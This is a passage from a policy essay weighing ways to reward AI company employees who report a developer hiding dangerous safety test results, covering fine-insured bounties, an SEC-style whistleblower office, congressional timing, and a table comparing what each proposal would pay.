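Suppose a legislature set a $20 million fine for knowingly leaving a dangerous test out of a safety report. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show that it was insured for that amount. If the insurer expected a 2 percent chance of a successful claim each year, the insurance would cost at least $400,000 a year. The insurer would want to see the developer's test records before setting a price, and would charge careless developers more.

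The employee would keep the whole fine instead of at most 30 percent. On the previous section's assumptions, the $20 million fine would be worth about $1.6 million to the engineer today, which is more than she expects to lose. A fine of about $14 million would be enough to persuade her to report, compared with $47 million under an SEC-style program. A company would also find it harder to buy her silence, because any offer larger than her award would also be larger than the fine.

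But insurance would again allow the conspiracy that Beri and Baker want to prevent. If the insurer pays the whole fine, a manager could hide a test, let a friendly employee prove it and take half the reward. The insurer could refuse to cover deliberate offences, and California law already exempts insurers from liability for losses a customer causes wilfully. But most tests worth reporting are withheld deliberately, so the developer would have to pay those fines itself. A large developer could easily afford $20 million, so insurance would matter more for small companies or for a much larger fine.

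The insurer's inspections might not help the public either. If an inspector found a hidden test, publishing it could trigger the fine that the insurer had promised to pay, so the insurer would prefer to make the developer fix the problem quietly. The law could require inspectors to tell a regulator, but developers might then show them less.

A court would check each claim, and the employee wouldn't need an agency's permission to bring one. This is the main advantage over the other proposals, but it also exposes the idea to the constitutional objections to qui tam suits. Letting the government end a claim would answer some of those objections but would give up part of that advantage.

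A $20 million prize could attract the kind of outsiders who sued companies over false patent numbers. The law should therefore limit the prize to cases of deliberate concealment and make people who bring clearly baseless claims pay the developer's costs.

### Should protection come first?

Congress has good reason to pass legal protection now and leave rewards until later. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is already before it and, unlike an SEC-style reward, would help staff who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Delaying rewards would also give an office time to hire people who can understand the reports.

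Beri and Baker also warn that a very generous program might make AI companies more hostile to later rules, and that the companies could cite it as a reason to resist audits. They therefore suggest that, depending on the circumstances, governments could start with rewards for reporting breaches of a few laws and gradually cover more laws.

If Congress protects AI whistleblowers but puts off creating rewards for them, the rewards could take many years to arrive. Congress protected corporate whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 but didn't create the SEC's awards until 2010, after a financial crisis. Even after Congress approves a reward, an agency can take years to set it up, and the vehicle-safety regulator took nine years to finish its rules. If Congress protected AI staff in 2027 and both delays were repeated, the reward program wouldn't be complete until 2044.

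The House chips amendment would partly make up for a delay in passing it, because it would reward reports about violations that happened before it became law, but the reports must be made afterwards. If a reward for AI reports had the same rule, an employee who expected Congress to pass it would have a reason to keep quiet until then, while a dangerous model stayed on sale. A bill could avoid this by also covering reports made between its introduction and its passage, although nobody could be sure that it would pass.

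Rewards don't seem to be the main obstacle to AI whistleblower bills in Congress. The Senate passed the chips bill, which includes rewards, without objection. Four months later, Grassley tried to pass his protection bill the same way and evidently failed. The chips bill had the advantage of relying on existing export controls and fines and targeting smugglers who supplied a foreign rival. AI safety bills affect powerful American companies and often require new rules.

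Congress could pass whistleblower protections first without delaying rewards for years. Any bill that creates duties and fines for frontier developers, such as the FRONTIER Act, could include whistleblower awards from the start. Legislators could initially limit awards to reports that a developer deliberately concealed test results, which would keep the number of reports manageable.

### What each proposal would pay for the withheld test

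The amounts below assume that the employee proves her case and the fine is collected in full. The amounts for Beri and Baker's office apply the SEC's percentages to either one maximum fine under California's SB 53 or 90 days of maximum fines under the House draft on AI. The amounts for the fine-insured bounty are based on the hypothetical $20 million fine.

| Proposal | What the law still has to provide | Who checks the report | If the agency won't act | What the employee receives |
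|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker's office | The office, and AI rules with large fines | The office | She gets nothing | $100,000–300,000 in California, or $9–27 million under the House draft |
| A reward added to *Certified Safe*'s approval system | An approval system and a payment | The regulator that approves models | She gets nothing | Whatever payment the law sets |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | The bill itself | The Commerce Department | She gets nothing | Nothing, because hiding a test doesn't break export controls |
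| AB 2021 | A new bill, since this one has almost certainly died | CalPrivacy | She gets nothing | Nothing, or $150,000–330,000 if California used the same percentages for SB 53 |
| Fine-insured bounty | A fixed fine, compulsory insurance and a right to sue | A court | She can still sue | $20 million |
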